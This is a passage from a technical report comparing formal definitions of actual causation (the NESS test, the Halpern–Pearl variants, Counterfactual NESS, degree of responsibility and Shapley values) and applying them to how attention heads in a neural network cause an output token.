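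This gives Wright an answer to Halpern's dilemma. Poison kills through a series of steps inside a living body, each covered by its own law, and the shot prevented the later steps. Victoria would have been dead either way, but if she was already dead when the poison was due to act, her death was not an instance of the laws about poison. This answer helps less with the open-ended list of immunities and antidotes. According to Beckers, Wright accepts that people never state a causal law in full. For a neural network the list is finite, since the code and the weights specify everything that can affect the output.

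Fumerton and Kress think this answer seriously weakens Wright's analysis of the concept of causation, because an analysis that relies on causal laws comes close to defining causation in terms of itself. They say that no philosopher has managed to separate causal from lawful sufficiency without relying on the idea of a cause. They allow that the test could still be valuable to someone willing to take causal sufficiency for granted.

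That concession is enough for studying networks. Halpern considers the same worry about causal models and denies that they are circular, because their equations describe only the effects of interventions. Circularity is a strong objection to Wright's claim to have explained what causation is, but it has little force against using his test where the equations are already known.

### A main head and its silent backup

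Beckers treats each equation in a causal model as a combination of Wright's causal laws, which allows him to state the NESS test formally. He does so in three steps:

- A set of variables with their actual values is sufficient for a result if the equation for that result yields it whatever values the remaining variables take.
- A condition is a direct NESS cause if it belongs to a sufficient set and the rest of that set is not sufficient.
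- A condition is a NESS cause if a chain of direct NESS causes leads from it to the result.

The chain requirement rules out the poisoning as a cause once the model includes a variable for whether the poison took effect. The poison takes effect only if Victoria drinks the poisoned tea and nobody shoots her first. She dies if the poison takes effect or if Sharon shoots her. The shot is sufficient by itself for Victoria's death. Any chain from the poisoning to her death would have to pass through the poison taking effect, which never happened.

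Beckers also discusses an assassin in training whose supervisor stands ready to fire if he loses his nerve. The trainee shoots, and the victim dies. A main attention head with a silent backup works in the same way. Let Main and Backup be 1 if the head is active and 0 if it is not:

Backup = 1 − Main

Token = max(Main, Backup)

On the original prompt, Main is 1 and Backup is 0. The main head's activity is sufficient for the token whatever the backup does. Without that condition, the set is empty and no longer sufficient, because both heads could be 0. The main head is therefore a NESS cause of the token. The backup is not, because its actual value is 0, which does nothing to produce the token.

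Removing either head alone leaves the token unchanged, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish them. The NESS test does, because one head was active and the other was not, which a researcher can check in the activations from the original run. But if the backup had already been partly active, its contribution would count toward the sum like any other.

Lawful sufficiency would give the wrong answer here too. The backup's weights guarantee that it will produce the token if the main head fails, and otherwise the main head produces it. So the idle backup's weights are part of a set of facts that entails the token, just as the second bridge was part of a set that entailed the ship's delay. The NESS test distinguishes the two heads only if sufficiency means causal sufficiency.

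Halpern offered his own formal version in 2008. He calls a set strongly sufficient if it guarantees the outcome and still guarantees it when any other facts from the actual situation are added. In his version, a cause is always a single condition, whereas the groups-only view allows only groups. His test gives the right result for the original prompt, because adding the fact that the backup was silent leaves the main head as the only source of the token.

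After a researcher ablates the main head, the backup is active and the token depends on it. But Beckers shows that in the equivalent case, where the trainee doesn't shoot and the supervisor does, Halpern's version does not count the supervisor's shot as a cause, because Halpern keeps the other equations in effect when he checks for sufficiency. Since one head can always replace the other, the token is guaranteed before anything goes into the set, so nothing in the set is necessary. Beckers's definition does count the active backup as a cause.

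### What Counterfactual NESS adds

Beckers's version has its own problem in the ablated run. The main head's inactivity is a direct NESS cause of the backup's activity, which is a direct NESS cause of the token. By the chain rule, the main head's inactivity therefore caused the token, which is odd because the main head would have produced the same token if it had been active. Beckers notes that if Suzy doesn't throw her rock and Billy's breaks the bottle, the NESS definition counts her not throwing as a cause of the breakage, a result he calls unacceptable.

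To prevent this, an earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens counts a NESS cause as a cause only if it has some alternative value that would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. The main head's silence fails this condition because its activity would also have caused the token. But its activity in the original run fails too, because its silence would have caused the token through the backup.

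The Counterfactual NESS definition compares paths instead. A NESS cause reaches the outcome along a path, which is the series of variables in between. It is a Counterfactual NESS cause if some alternative value would not have led to the same outcome along that path or any shortened version of it. In the original run, the active main head produces the token directly. If it had been silent, the backup would have produced the token, and the backup is not on the direct path, so the main head is a cause. In the ablated run, the main head's silence leads to the token through the backup. If the main head had been active, it would have produced the token directly. The direct path is a shortened version of the path through the backup, so the main head's silence is not a cause.

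Most people would want both results, but the reason for the asymmetry is open to question. Beckers argues that a cause should make a difference to how the outcome came about. The main head's silence also made such a difference, because without it the backup would not have been involved. The definition excludes the silence only because a path with a step removed doesn't count as a new one.

All eleven heads remain causes under the extra condition, as long as their activations enter the token's equation directly. A head at zero never helps to produce the token, so its alternative value of zero is not a NESS cause along any path.

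Adding a separate variable for the exact total to the model changes which components count as causes. The addition is realistic because the residual stream carries such a total. Every head is needed for the total to be exactly 11, and a total of 11 is sufficient for the token, so each head is still a NESS cause by the chain rule. But in the example with contributions of 5, 2 and 1, the same reasoning makes the two weak components causes too, because the total would not have been exactly 8 without them. Even a component that opposed the token would be a cause of it, because it also helped determine the exact total.

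Fumerton and Kress describe a similar effect when a theory of causation defines the outcome in full detail. A pedestrian near a shooting exerts a tiny gravitational pull on the bullet, and so counts as a cause of the victim's dying in exactly that way. Counterfactual NESS avoids this result for the 2 and the 1, because without either of them a slightly lower total would have produced the token along the same path. But it also excludes all eleven heads for the same reason, since a total of 10 would have produced the token just as 11 did.

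Wright's account of causal laws suggests a solution. A causal law contains only conditions that are needed for the result, and the token needs only a total of at least T, not a total of exactly 11. If the intermediate variable records only whether the total reached T, the chain rule no longer turns every small contribution into a cause, and the subset-sum rule applies again. Under both definitions, all eleven heads are then causes, and the components that contribute 2 and 1 are not.

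## How far Halpern–Pearl contingencies go beyond the NESS test

Wright's test allows a person to leave five of the eleven heads out of a sufficient set, even though those heads stay on. The definitions that Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and 2005, Original HP and Updated HP, allow a person to suppose that the five heads were off. Such a supposition is called a contingency. Both approaches make each of the eleven heads a cause, but in some other cases, supposing something false leads to a different answer than leaving something out.

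### Original and Updated HP

Both definitions share conditions AC1 and AC3 with Modified HP. AC1 requires that the candidate cause and the outcome both happened, and AC3 requires that the candidate contain nothing superfluous. The definitions differ from Modified HP in AC2, which, as Beckers states it, starts by dividing the model's variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains the candidate cause X and any variables through which it might act, and W contains the rest. Let w be any values that the variables in W could take, including values they didn't actually have.

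- **AC2(a), in both definitions:** If X takes some alternative value x′ and W takes the values w, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC2(b), Original HP:** If X keeps its actual value and W takes the values w, the outcome happens. It must still happen if we reset any of the other variables in Z to their actual values.
- **AC2(b), Updated HP:** The same must hold if only some of the variables in W take the values w, while the others behave as they normally would.

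Modified HP requires w to be the actual values. Beckers points out that both versions of AC2(b) then hold automatically, so Modified HP doesn't need the clause.

To show that head 1 is a cause, let W contain heads 2 to 6 and set them to zero. With head 1 on, six heads are active and the margin is 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, so the model outputs its token. With head 1 off, the margin is 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so it outputs the rival instead. This satisfies AC2(a) and Original HP's AC2(b). Updated HP also requires the model to output its token when head 1 is on and only some of the five are off. It does, because each head left on raises the margin. Head 1 is therefore a cause under both definitions, and so is every other head.

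### The case for contingencies

Original and Updated HP give the answer most people expect about overdetermination. If lightning and a match would each have started the forest fire alone, both definitions count each one as a cause, rather than only the two together. Halpern explains the contingency as removing something that hides the candidate cause's effect. Here the match hides the lightning's effect, so we consider what the lightning does without the match.

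An unlimited choice of contingencies would also make Billy's throw a cause of the broken bottle, since the bottle would have depended on it if Suzy hadn't thrown. AC2(b) prevents this by requiring that the bottle still break when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy does, even if we reset "Billy's rock hits the bottle" to its actual value, false. The bottle doesn't break under those conditions, so Billy's throw is not a cause. The same clauses apply to a main attention head with a silent backup. If we hold the backup at zero, the token depends on the main head, so the main head is a cause.

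Halpern also sees a formal definition as useful because nobody has to decide what the English word "sufficient" means, and people who disagree about a cause can argue about which causal model best describes the case.

Beckers doubts that AC2(b) works as a sufficiency condition, although Halpern describes it as one. The NESS test requires a set of actual conditions, but the values in w may never have occurred, so X and W together need not be such a set. Halpern and Pearl also defined a stricter relation, strong causation, in which the outcome must follow whatever values W takes. They judged it too strong, but Beckers thinks it expresses a kind of sufficiency. If he is right, choosing a contingency is not always equivalent to choosing a sufficient set, and we have to check whether it is for each kind of model.

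### Where the definitions agree

Consider a simple network in which all the components are in one layer, so none affects another, and each is either on or off. Each component that is on adds a positive amount to a total, and the token appears if the total reaches a positive threshold T. Under the definitions as Beckers states them, it follows that the NESS elements, the Updated HP causes and the parts of Modified HP causes in this network are the same components.

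*From NESS to Updated HP.* Let c be a necessary element of a sufficient set S. If we switch off every active component outside S, the token appears when c is on and disappears when c is off. Switching some of those components back on while c is on can only raise the total, so AC2(b) holds and c is an Updated HP cause.

To show that every Updated HP cause also passes the NESS test, let c be an Updated HP cause under some contingency, which may switch some active components off and some idle components on. Updated HP requires the token to appear even if we do only the switching off, so the components that remain active, including c, form a sufficient set. If we remove c from this set, the total is no higher than it was in the full contingency without c, where the token was absent. So c is necessary for the set to be sufficient.

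A blocking set is a set of components whose joint replacement changes the output, and it is minimal if no proper subset is also a blocking set. Because no component here affects another, the causes under Modified HP are exactly the minimal blocking sets. The previous section showed why every NESS element belongs to one of them. Conversely, suppose c belongs to a minimal blocking set B. The active components outside B are sufficient for the output with c but not without it, so c is a NESS element. A component therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set.

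Minimal sufficient sets and minimal blocking sets can be very different. If four components contribute 5, 2, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 4, the minimal sufficient sets are the 5 by itself and the other three components together. The minimal blocking sets are the three pairs that include the 5. Each of the four components belongs to at least one set of each kind.

Updated HP could in principle count a group as a cause, but Halpern proves that this doesn't happen when nothing else in the model affects the members of the group. He also gives conditions under which Updated HP agrees with his formal version of the NESS test. These conditions are complicated, but he says they hold in all the standard examples in the literature.

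In this kind of network, supposing that heads were off, as a Halpern–Pearl contingency does, gives no more freedom than leaving them out of the NESS test's sufficient set. Real networks are more complicated because they have components that are silent on a given prompt, activations that vary in strength, and early components that affect later ones.

### Switching on a silent head

In the example with contributions of 5, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 4, the heads contributing 2 and 1 were not causes under Wright's test. The network could also have a fourth head that is silent on this prompt but would add 3 if it fired. This head contributes nothing here, so it seems that it shouldn't affect whether the head contributing 2 is a cause.

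Under Original HP, the 2 is a cause. In the contingency where the 5 and the 1 are off and the silent head is on, the silent head contributes 3. With the 2, the total is 3 + 2 = 5, and the token appears. Without it, the total is 3, and the token disappears. The 1 has to be off because otherwise 3 + 1 would reach the threshold without the 2. The 1 is also a cause, because if we switch off the 2 instead, 3 + 1 = 4 reaches the threshold and 3 alone does not.

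Updated HP doesn't allow this. The token would also have to appear if we switched off the 5 and the 1 and left the fourth head silent, but then the total is only 2. The NESS test gives the same answer because the fourth head's firing is not an actual condition, so it can't be part of the set.

Under the NESS test, a component that contributes w is a cause if some of the other active components add up to at least T − w but less than T. Original HP uses the same range but lets the sum include any other component in the model, active or not. A network with many silent components has a huge number of such sums, so original HP would count almost every supporting component as a cause because of what other components might have contributed.

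Halpern and Pearl tightened their definition because of a case with the same structure, which Pearl and Mark Hopkins had published in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. The original HP definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it allows the contingency in which B shoots and C doesn't. The updated definition doesn't count it as a cause, because if we change only C's action, B still doesn't shoot and the prisoner lives.

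Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, later argued that the change may not have been needed. If the model has an extra variable for "A loads and B shoots", Original HP no longer counts the loading as a cause, because AC2(b) lets us reset that variable to its actual value, 0. He shows that adding variables always makes Original HP usable in this way. The same method would work for the silent head, with a variable for "the silent head and the 2 are both on". But he also says that adding a variable commits us to being able to intervene on it. He accepts variables that only help someone describe a situation and have no physical counterpart. A network researcher, who can check whether any neuron computes the combination, has less reason to accept them. If the later layers only add everything up, no such neuron exists, and Updated HP is the safer choice.

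### Contributions that come in degrees

So far each component has been either on or off. Halpern takes a pollution case from Wright's 2001 article that shows what changes when causes can vary in amount. One defendant discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause the injury. The 15 units would have caused the injury on their own, but the 13 would have caused it only in combination with some of the 15.

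Halpern's answer under Updated HP depends on what the larger polluter could have done. If it could discharge only 0 or 15 units, the smaller polluter is not a cause. If it could discharge any whole number of units up to 15, we may suppose it discharged 4. The total is then 17 with the smaller discharge and 4 without it, so the smaller polluter is a cause. Halpern thinks the model should reflect the options the defendant really had, such as whether it could only switch the discharge on or off or could also control the flow.

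He says the NESS test depends on the range of values in the same way, because the smaller polluter belongs to a suitable set if a discharge of 4 units is a possible event. But his own statement of the test requires every event in the set to have occurred, and the larger polluter discharged 15 units, not 4. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, reaches the opposite conclusion in a case with the same structure. Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison and Jane gives him half a dose, and each could have given any whole percentage of a dose. Jane is a cause of Bob's death under Original and Updated HP, but not under the NESS test or Modified HP.

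The two readings differ over whether part of a discharge may enter the set. The larger polluter did discharge at least 4 units, and this fact guarantees the injury when combined with the 13 units but not by itself. If such facts may enter the set, the smaller polluter is a NESS element, and so is the 2 in the 5-2-1 example, because a contribution of at least 3 from the strongest component is enough with the 2 but not without it.

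Splitting a contribution calls for some caution because it replaces a fact with a weaker one, which is also how wearing a blue shirt came to count as a cause of a fire. But splitting is much less risky, because the weaker fact concerns only one component and its own amount. A component that contributes nothing still can't qualify, since adding zero to a total that falls short leaves it short. The results for unequal contributions in the previous section therefore depend on treating each activation as a single condition that one must include whole or leave out.

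For attention heads, the model with many values seems more accurate. A head's activation can vary continuously, and a researcher can scale it down as easily as remove it. If the causal model allows this, every positive contributor is a cause under Updated HP, as the following argument shows. Let a component contribute w, let the others contribute R in total, and suppose that w + R is at least T. As before, w and T are above zero and there are no opposing components. Scale the others down together until they contribute

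s = max(0, T − w)

This is always possible, because R is at least zero and at least T − w. The token appears with the component, because s + w is at least T, and disappears without it, because s is less than T. With the component present, the token still appears if we restore any of the others to full strength, so Updated HP's AC2(b) holds. In the 5-2-1 example, scaling the 5 and the 2 to three-sevenths of their actual values brings their sum to 3, and the token then depends on the 1.

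Under Halpern–Pearl contingencies, a contribution can be a cause however small it is. Halpern describes one voter who controls 8 votes and another who controls 3. If they can't split their blocks, only the larger voter is a cause of the victory. If they can, both are, and he notes that the smaller voter would still be a cause with one vote against the other's 1,000.

Dyrkolbotn would welcome this result. Few people would deny that Jane was a cause of Bob's death if she had given 99% of a lethal dose, even though Julie gave a full dose, but many would deny it if Jane had given 1%. He doubts that anyone can say at what dose between these she becomes a cause, and he prefers to use "cause" for anything that makes a causal contribution. This avoids an arbitrary threshold, but the word then applies equally to a component that supplied nearly all the support and one that supplied almost none.

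He also objects to letting Jane's status depend on what Julie could have done. In the original case, Julie could have given nothing, which would have saved Bob by itself. If her only alternative had been half a dose, saving Bob would have required changing Jane's dose too, and Modified HP would count Jane as part of a cause. A researcher's choice of reference value can have the same effect. In the 5-2-1 example, replacing the 5 with zero is enough to remove the token, so the 2 is not part of a cause. If the reference value for the 5 comes from another prompt on which it contributes 2.5, replacing it leaves 5.5, which is still enough for the token. Replacing the 2 with zero as well leaves 3.5, which is not enough. The 2 is now part of a Modified HP cause, although the original run is unchanged.

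### Components that affect one another

Once early components affect later ones, Updated HP can be stricter than the NESS test as well as more permissive, and Modified HP can exclude components that both of them count. Suppose that head D makes head X fire, and that either head is enough to produce the token:

X = D

Token = max(X, D)

Removing head D also stops head X from firing, so the token disappears and D is a cause by itself under Modified HP. Removing X leaves D in place, so the token remains. X is not part of a cause under Modified HP either, because removing D alone is enough and a set containing both heads would not be minimal. Under the NESS test, X is a cause because its firing is sufficient for the token. X is also a cause under Original and Updated HP, which let us suppose that D was off while X was on.

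Beckers discusses an objection to Modified HP that Rosenberg and Glymour based on this structure. A gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in shooting a victim, and any one shot would have been fatal. Modified HP counts only the leader as a cause of the death, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. A version of the objection applies to attention heads, even though they have no moral responsibility. X adds the same amount to the token's score whether D or the prompt made it fire, so it is hard to see why its status as a cause should depend on which one did.

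The second structure has three heads. Head A is enough to produce the token by itself, and so are X and D together, but A is also what makes D fire:

D = A

Token = max(min(X, D), A)

All three are on. X and D together guarantee the token whatever A does, and neither guarantees it alone, so both are NESS elements. Updated HP counts only one of these two heads, D, as a cause. X can make a difference only if A is off, but switching off A also switches off D, and the token then disappears even with X on. A contingency could switch D back on, but AC2(b) must also hold when we change only A, so X is not a cause. D is a cause because the token depends on it with A set to off and X left on.

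Beckers uses this example to argue that the definition is inconsistent. If the prompt makes D fire, or if D makes A fire rather than A making D fire, X is a cause under Updated HP and part of a cause under Modified HP. X, D and A have the same values in every version. A defender could reply that the cases really do differ in what produced D's activity, but would need to explain why that difference matters for X.

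Beckers also proves that any part of a Modified HP cause is an Updated HP cause, and that any part of an Updated HP cause is an Original HP cause. Neither implication holds in reverse. His strictest formal version of the NESS test requires a set that guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. A cause under this version is always an Original HP cause, but it need not be a cause under Updated HP or part of one under Modified HP, as the last example shows. Original HP is therefore the most permissive of these definitions, while Updated HP and the NESS test each include some components that the other excludes.

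| Candidate | NESS test | Part of a Modified HP cause | Updated HP | Original HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of eleven equal heads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The 2 in the 5-2-1 example | No | No | No | No |
| The 2, with a silent head of weight 3 | No | No | No | Yes |
| The 2, if activations can be scaled | Only if part of an activation may enter the set | No | Yes | Yes |
| X, when D makes it fire and either is enough | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
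| X, when it needs D and A makes D fire | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The phrase "part of an Updated HP cause" is needed because Updated HP sometimes counts a group of events as a cause without counting any of its members as a cause alone. In an example from Halpern's 2008 paper, a candidate wins if A votes for her or if two scanners both record B's vote. A can make both scanners read zero. Everyone votes for her. The two scanner readings together are a cause of her victory, but neither is a cause alone, because without A's vote the other scanner would have read zero. Halpern's version of the NESS test counts each reading as a cause.

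### Counterexamples from voting

Some of the best-known objections to Updated HP concern elections, and Halpern responds to them in a 2014 paper. In the first of two from Jonathan Livengood, a Republican wins easily in a strongly Republican district. Jill, who usually votes for Democrats, stays home because the process disgusts her. Jack, who usually votes for Republicans, stays home because he knows his vote won't matter. Under Updated HP, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory, because if enough other voters had switched sides, a vote for the Democrat from either of them would have changed the result.

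Halpern agrees that Jill and Jack should not have the same status. One solution is to treat their preferences as fixed background, so that the only question is whether they vote. Of the two abstentions, only Jill's is then a cause. Halpern finds this rather drastic and prefers to restrict contingencies by how normal they are. It would be very unusual for Jack to vote for a Democrat, so a contingency in which he does carries less weight or none.

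*Causality, Harm, and Elections* (Lang 2026) gives an example of people reasoning this way. Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the second round of the 2002 French presidential election, and he would probably have reached it if any one of several minor candidates had not run. Most people blamed Christiane Taubira, whose candidacy was the least expected because her party usually supported Jospin's.

Normality is less helpful for the eleven heads. In one of Halpern's versions, the contingency used to show dependence must be at least as normal as what actually happened. If all eleven heads usually fire on prompts of this kind, a run with six of them inactive is less normal than the actual run. None of the heads would then count as a cause, which is the but-for result that contingencies were meant to avoid. People assigning blame may want to ignore routine contributions, but a researcher who wants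 to know how a model produced a token usually doesn't.

In Livengood's other example, A gets 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. Under Updated HP, each vote for B is a cause of A's victory. Suppose eight of A's supporters had voted for C, making the count 9–2–8. If one of B's supporters had also voted for C, A and C would have tied at 9, so in that scenario the person's vote for B preserved A's victory. The votes for B would not have been causes if only A and B had been in the race.

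The NESS test doesn't count a vote for B as a cause of A's win. Such a vote can't help a set of votes guarantee that A wins, because the voters outside the set could all vote for B too. Modified HP doesn't count it as a cause either. If eight of A's supporters switch to B, B wins by 10 to 9, so a set that also includes one of B's supporters is not minimal.

A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so it can produce the same pattern. Suppose a head supports "John" when the output is "Mary", and its replacement value comes from a prompt on which it supports "Peter". In a contingency where "Peter" almost beats "Mary", "Mary" wins only because the head supports "John" instead of "Peter", so Updated HP counts the head as a cause of "Mary". Measuring the margin between "Mary" and one named rival prevents this. If the head only raises the score of "John", using zero as the replacement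 value also prevents it, because removing that support can't make "Mary" lose.

In a more complicated case from Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up or stay at the campfire. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up, the other three vote to stay, and the group goes on the round-up. Updated HP counts all five votes as causes, including the three against. For example, the third person's vote is a cause because of what would happen if the second person had voted to stay. The first person would then be alone in wanting the round-up and would get it, but if the third person switched to the round-up, the majority would decide and the group would stay.

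Halpern replies that the model leaves out how the group reached its decision. If we add a variable for each of the three rules, only the first two people's votes are causes, as most people would expect. He then describes the same voting system using different rules. The round-up wins if the first person votes for it, unless the second votes against it and exactly one of the last three votes for it. (A further clause covers cases in which the first person votes to stay.) Every combination of votes gives the same outcome as before, but on this description it seems reasonable to say that the three votes to stay helped, and those votes are causes in a model with variables for these rules.

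Beckers says that his preferred definition, which belongs to the NESS family, counts only the first two votes as causes, without any extra variables. The voting rules as stated don't support this. The first person's vote for the round-up and the three votes to stay together guarantee the round-up, whatever the second person does. If the second person votes for the round-up, the first two agree and it wins. If the second person votes to stay, the last four agree and the first person's choice wins. Without any one of the votes to stay, the set no longer guarantees the round-up, because changing that vote could let the majority win. Each vote to stay is therefore a necessary element of a sufficient set, so the ranch example is a problem for the NESS test as well as for Updated HP.

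If extra variables can solve these problems, they might also let people get any answer they want. Halpern shows that even when the added variables preserve all the relations among the original ones, repeated additions can make the same event alternate endlessly between being a cause and not being one. Under suitable assumptions about normality, an added variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, but later additions can't turn it back. In a network, a researcher can at least limit the variables to quantities the network computes.

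### Disagreement among current definitions

*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes the formal definition of actual causation as an open problem because existing definitions still disagree on standard examples. It focuses on a switch that sends current through one of two circuits, either of which turns on the same light. Most people would say that the switch's position didn't cause the light to come on. All three HP definitions count it as a cause, because the light depends on the switch when the unused circuit is held at zero. Counterfactual NESS also counts it as a cause. The earlier definition by Beckers and Vennekens does not, but it also denies that Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

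Their own definition requires every step between a cause and its outcome to be a cause too. A contingency may change only variables that stay the same when the candidate cause changes, and the candidate's alternative value must not itself count as a cause of the same outcome. The definition gives the expected answers about the switch, Suzy and overdetermination. It also counts each of the eleven heads as a cause, because the other heads don't change when one is turned off.

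It gives a different answer about a main head with a silent backup. In the model used earlier, the backup is on exactly when the main head is off, and either produces the token. Lee and Bareinboim analyze the same equations as a simplified switch and conclude that the main head's counterpart is not a cause. They hold that a case is a switch or preemption depending on the variables in the model. They count Suzy's throw as a cause in a model with separate variables for Billy's throw and for each rock hitting the bottle. A model of the two heads would need similar detail, such as whether the backup was available and what each head wrote to the residual stream.

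Like Modified HP, the new definition does not count the weaker contributor, the polluter that supplied 13 of the 28 units, as a cause, even if the larger polluter could have discharged any amount. The definition requires the candidate and the contingency together to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of the combined change could prevent the outcome. The smaller polluter fails this requirement because if the larger one had discharged nothing, the remaining 13 units would not have caused the injury.

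## The view that causal contribution should be graded

The definitions disagree about weak contributors mostly in small examples. When a hundred or more components of unequal strength support a token, nearly all of them are causes under the NESS test and Original and Updated HP, and nearly all are part of a cause under Modified HP. A list of the token's causes therefore includes almost every component that favored it, and the strongest has the same status as one 100,000 times weaker. On the graded view, an account of causation should also measure how much each component mattered.

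### Why nearly every component qualifies

Under Wright's test, a component that contributes w counts as a cause only if some set of other active components contributes at least T − w but less than T, the required total. A large network easily meets this condition, as the following estimate shows.

Suppose that 100 components contribute about 0.1 each, in slightly unequal amounts, so that together they contribute about 10. Let T be 5, and let one further component contribute a millionth of a unit. The 100 components have

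2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰

subsets. If we include each component with probability 1/2, the average sum is 5, and the standard deviation, which measures how far the sums typically lie from the average, is

√(100 × 0.1² × 1/4) = 0.5

The sums roughly follow a bell curve with a peak height of 1/(0.5 × √(2π)), or about 0.8 per unit. The tiny component needs a sum in a window one millionth of a unit wide, just below 5. The number of subsets in that window is about

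1.27 × 10³⁰ × 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10²⁴

One subset in the window would be enough to make the component a cause, and there are about a trillion trillion. A threshold further from the middle would make little difference. If T were 7, the window would still contain about 3 × 10²⁰ subsets.

The estimate assumes that the contributions follow no common pattern, so that their sums spread out smoothly. It fails if the contributions are exactly equal. A hundred components that each contribute exactly 0.1 still have 10³⁰ subsets, but those subsets have only 101 different sums, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. If T is 5.05, the nearest sum below it is 5, and a component has to contribute at least 0.05 to make up the difference. The sums for the eleven heads have similar gaps. A twelfth head that contributed 0.6 would be a NESS element, but one that contributed 0.4 would not, because it would bring five of the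 others only to 5.4, and six of them reach the threshold without it.

Exact equality is unlikely in a trained network. Rounding is a more realistic limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighboring numbers near 5 are about half a millionth apart, so a much smaller contribution could disappear. If a researcher may scale activations down, as Updated HP permits, every positive contributor is a cause even without the estimate.

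### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a grade in 2004 that builds on the Halpern–Pearl definitions. A component that is not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. A component that is a cause has the degree

1/(N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of changes to other variables that would make the outcome depend on it. For a but-for cause, N is 0 and the degree is 1.

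The token comes to depend on head 1 once a researcher has switched off five of the other ten heads, so head 1, like every other head, has a degree of 1/6. Halpern gives the same figure for each voter in the 11–0 election, and 1/501 for each voter in a 1,001–0 election. If a hundred equal heads support a token that requires 51 of them, a researcher has to switch off 49 heads before the token depends on any one of the rest, so each head has a degree of 1/50. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, and for the eleven heads they add up to 11/6.

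This grade is closely related to the view that only groups are causes. Suppose that heads are either on or off, none affects another, and all contributions are positive. The N heads that a researcher switches off, together with the candidate, form the smallest minimal blocking set that contains the candidate. The candidate's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of that set. The eleven heads have 462 minimal blocking sets of six heads each, so each head scores 1/6.

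The score therefore also depends on the reference value. When each replaced head subtracts one unit instead of adding nothing, three replacements are enough to change the token, so head 1's degree is 1/3 instead of 1/6, although the original run is the same.

Averaging this score over prompts can give the same value to heads that behave differently. A head that is a but-for cause on one prompt in ten and does nothing on the rest averages 1/10, and so does a head that is one of many redundant contributors, with N equal to 9, on every prompt. Halpern describes a similar case, a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has a live bullet and the marksmen don't know which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has an expected degree of 1/10, which Chockler and Halpern call the degree of blame.

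### Taking size into account

Degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed to make a cause critical, not on the size of its contribution. If the voters with 8 and 3 votes in Halpern's example can both split their votes, the larger voter has a degree of 1. The smaller has a degree of 1/2, because one change, such as a 4–4 split by the larger voter, makes the smaller one decisive. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had 1,000. In the network of 100 unequal components, a component that contributes 0.1 and one that contributes a millionth both become critical once a researcher removes about half of the others, so both score about 1/50.

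Halpern admits that the definition is naive and sketches some alternatives. One uses 1/2ᴺ, which lowers the score of each of the eleven heads to 1/32 but still ignores size. Another gives every variable a weight and replaces N with the total weight of the variables that have to change. With a weight of 8 for the larger voter, the smaller voter's degree falls from 1/2 to 1/9. Halpern is wary of this because someone has to choose the weights, but in a network the measured contributions could serve as the weights.

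Even so, the weighted version wouldn't distinguish the tiny component from the others. The formula uses the weights of the components a researcher removes, but not the candidate's weight. In the network of 100, the researcher has to remove about 5 units whether the candidate contributes 0.1 or a millionth, so it would score about 1/6 either way.

A more promising suggestion is to grade a candidate cause by the share of possible changes that make it critical. The voter with 8 votes can change their vote in eight ways, by giving the election candidate between 0 and 7 votes instead of all 8. Three of these changes (splits of 3–5, 4–4 and 5–3) make the voter with 3 votes decisive, so the smaller voter's degree is 3/8. By this measure, a single vote beside a block of 1,000 would score 1/1,000, because only an even split of the block makes it decisive.

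Halpern says he has not explored what this change would imply. In the network of 100 components, the earlier estimate implies that a component that contributes w is critical in about 0.8 × w of all subsets when T is near the middle of the range. A component that contributes 0.1 therefore scores about 0.08, and one that contributes a millionth scores about 0.0000008. When there are many unequal components, the score is nearly proportional to the contribution.

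The Shapley value, a measure from economics, also averages over many situations. Lando and Schweizer (2021) discuss it in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* as a measure of each injurer's average marginal contribution to a victim's loss. Applying it to a token means imagining the components being switched on one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, the component that brings the total up to the threshold gets the credit. A component's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it gets the credit.

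The following table, calculated for this report, compares these grades for four components that contribute 5, 2, 1 and 1 toward a threshold of 4. All four are NESS elements.

| Contribution | Share of the total | Degree of responsibility | Share of changes that make it critical | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5/9 | 1/2 | 7/7 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/12 |
| 1 (each) | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1/7 | 1/12 |

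Degree of responsibility gives every component the same score. The two columns on the right separate the 5 from the rest, but they give the 2 the same score as the 1s. Without the 5, producing the token requires all three of the others, so the 2's larger contribution doesn't raise its score. The count of changes also gives the 5 a score of 1, which Chockler and Halpern's scale reserves for but-for causes, even though the model would still have produced the token without it.

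Giving unequal contributors the same degree of responsibility may be correct. Halpern adds a third voter, who casts 10 votes for the other candidate. The first two voters, who cast 8 and 3 votes, then win by 11 to 10, and he thinks many people would hold both fully responsible.

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) grades causes differently, by how normal the relevant alternative would have been. This can explain why people single out one event as "the" cause. Applied to a network, it would rank a component that is usually inactive above an equally strong one that is active on almost every prompt. That could help a researcher find what was unusual about a run, but it doesn't measure how much the component contributed.

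### How people assign responsibility in groups

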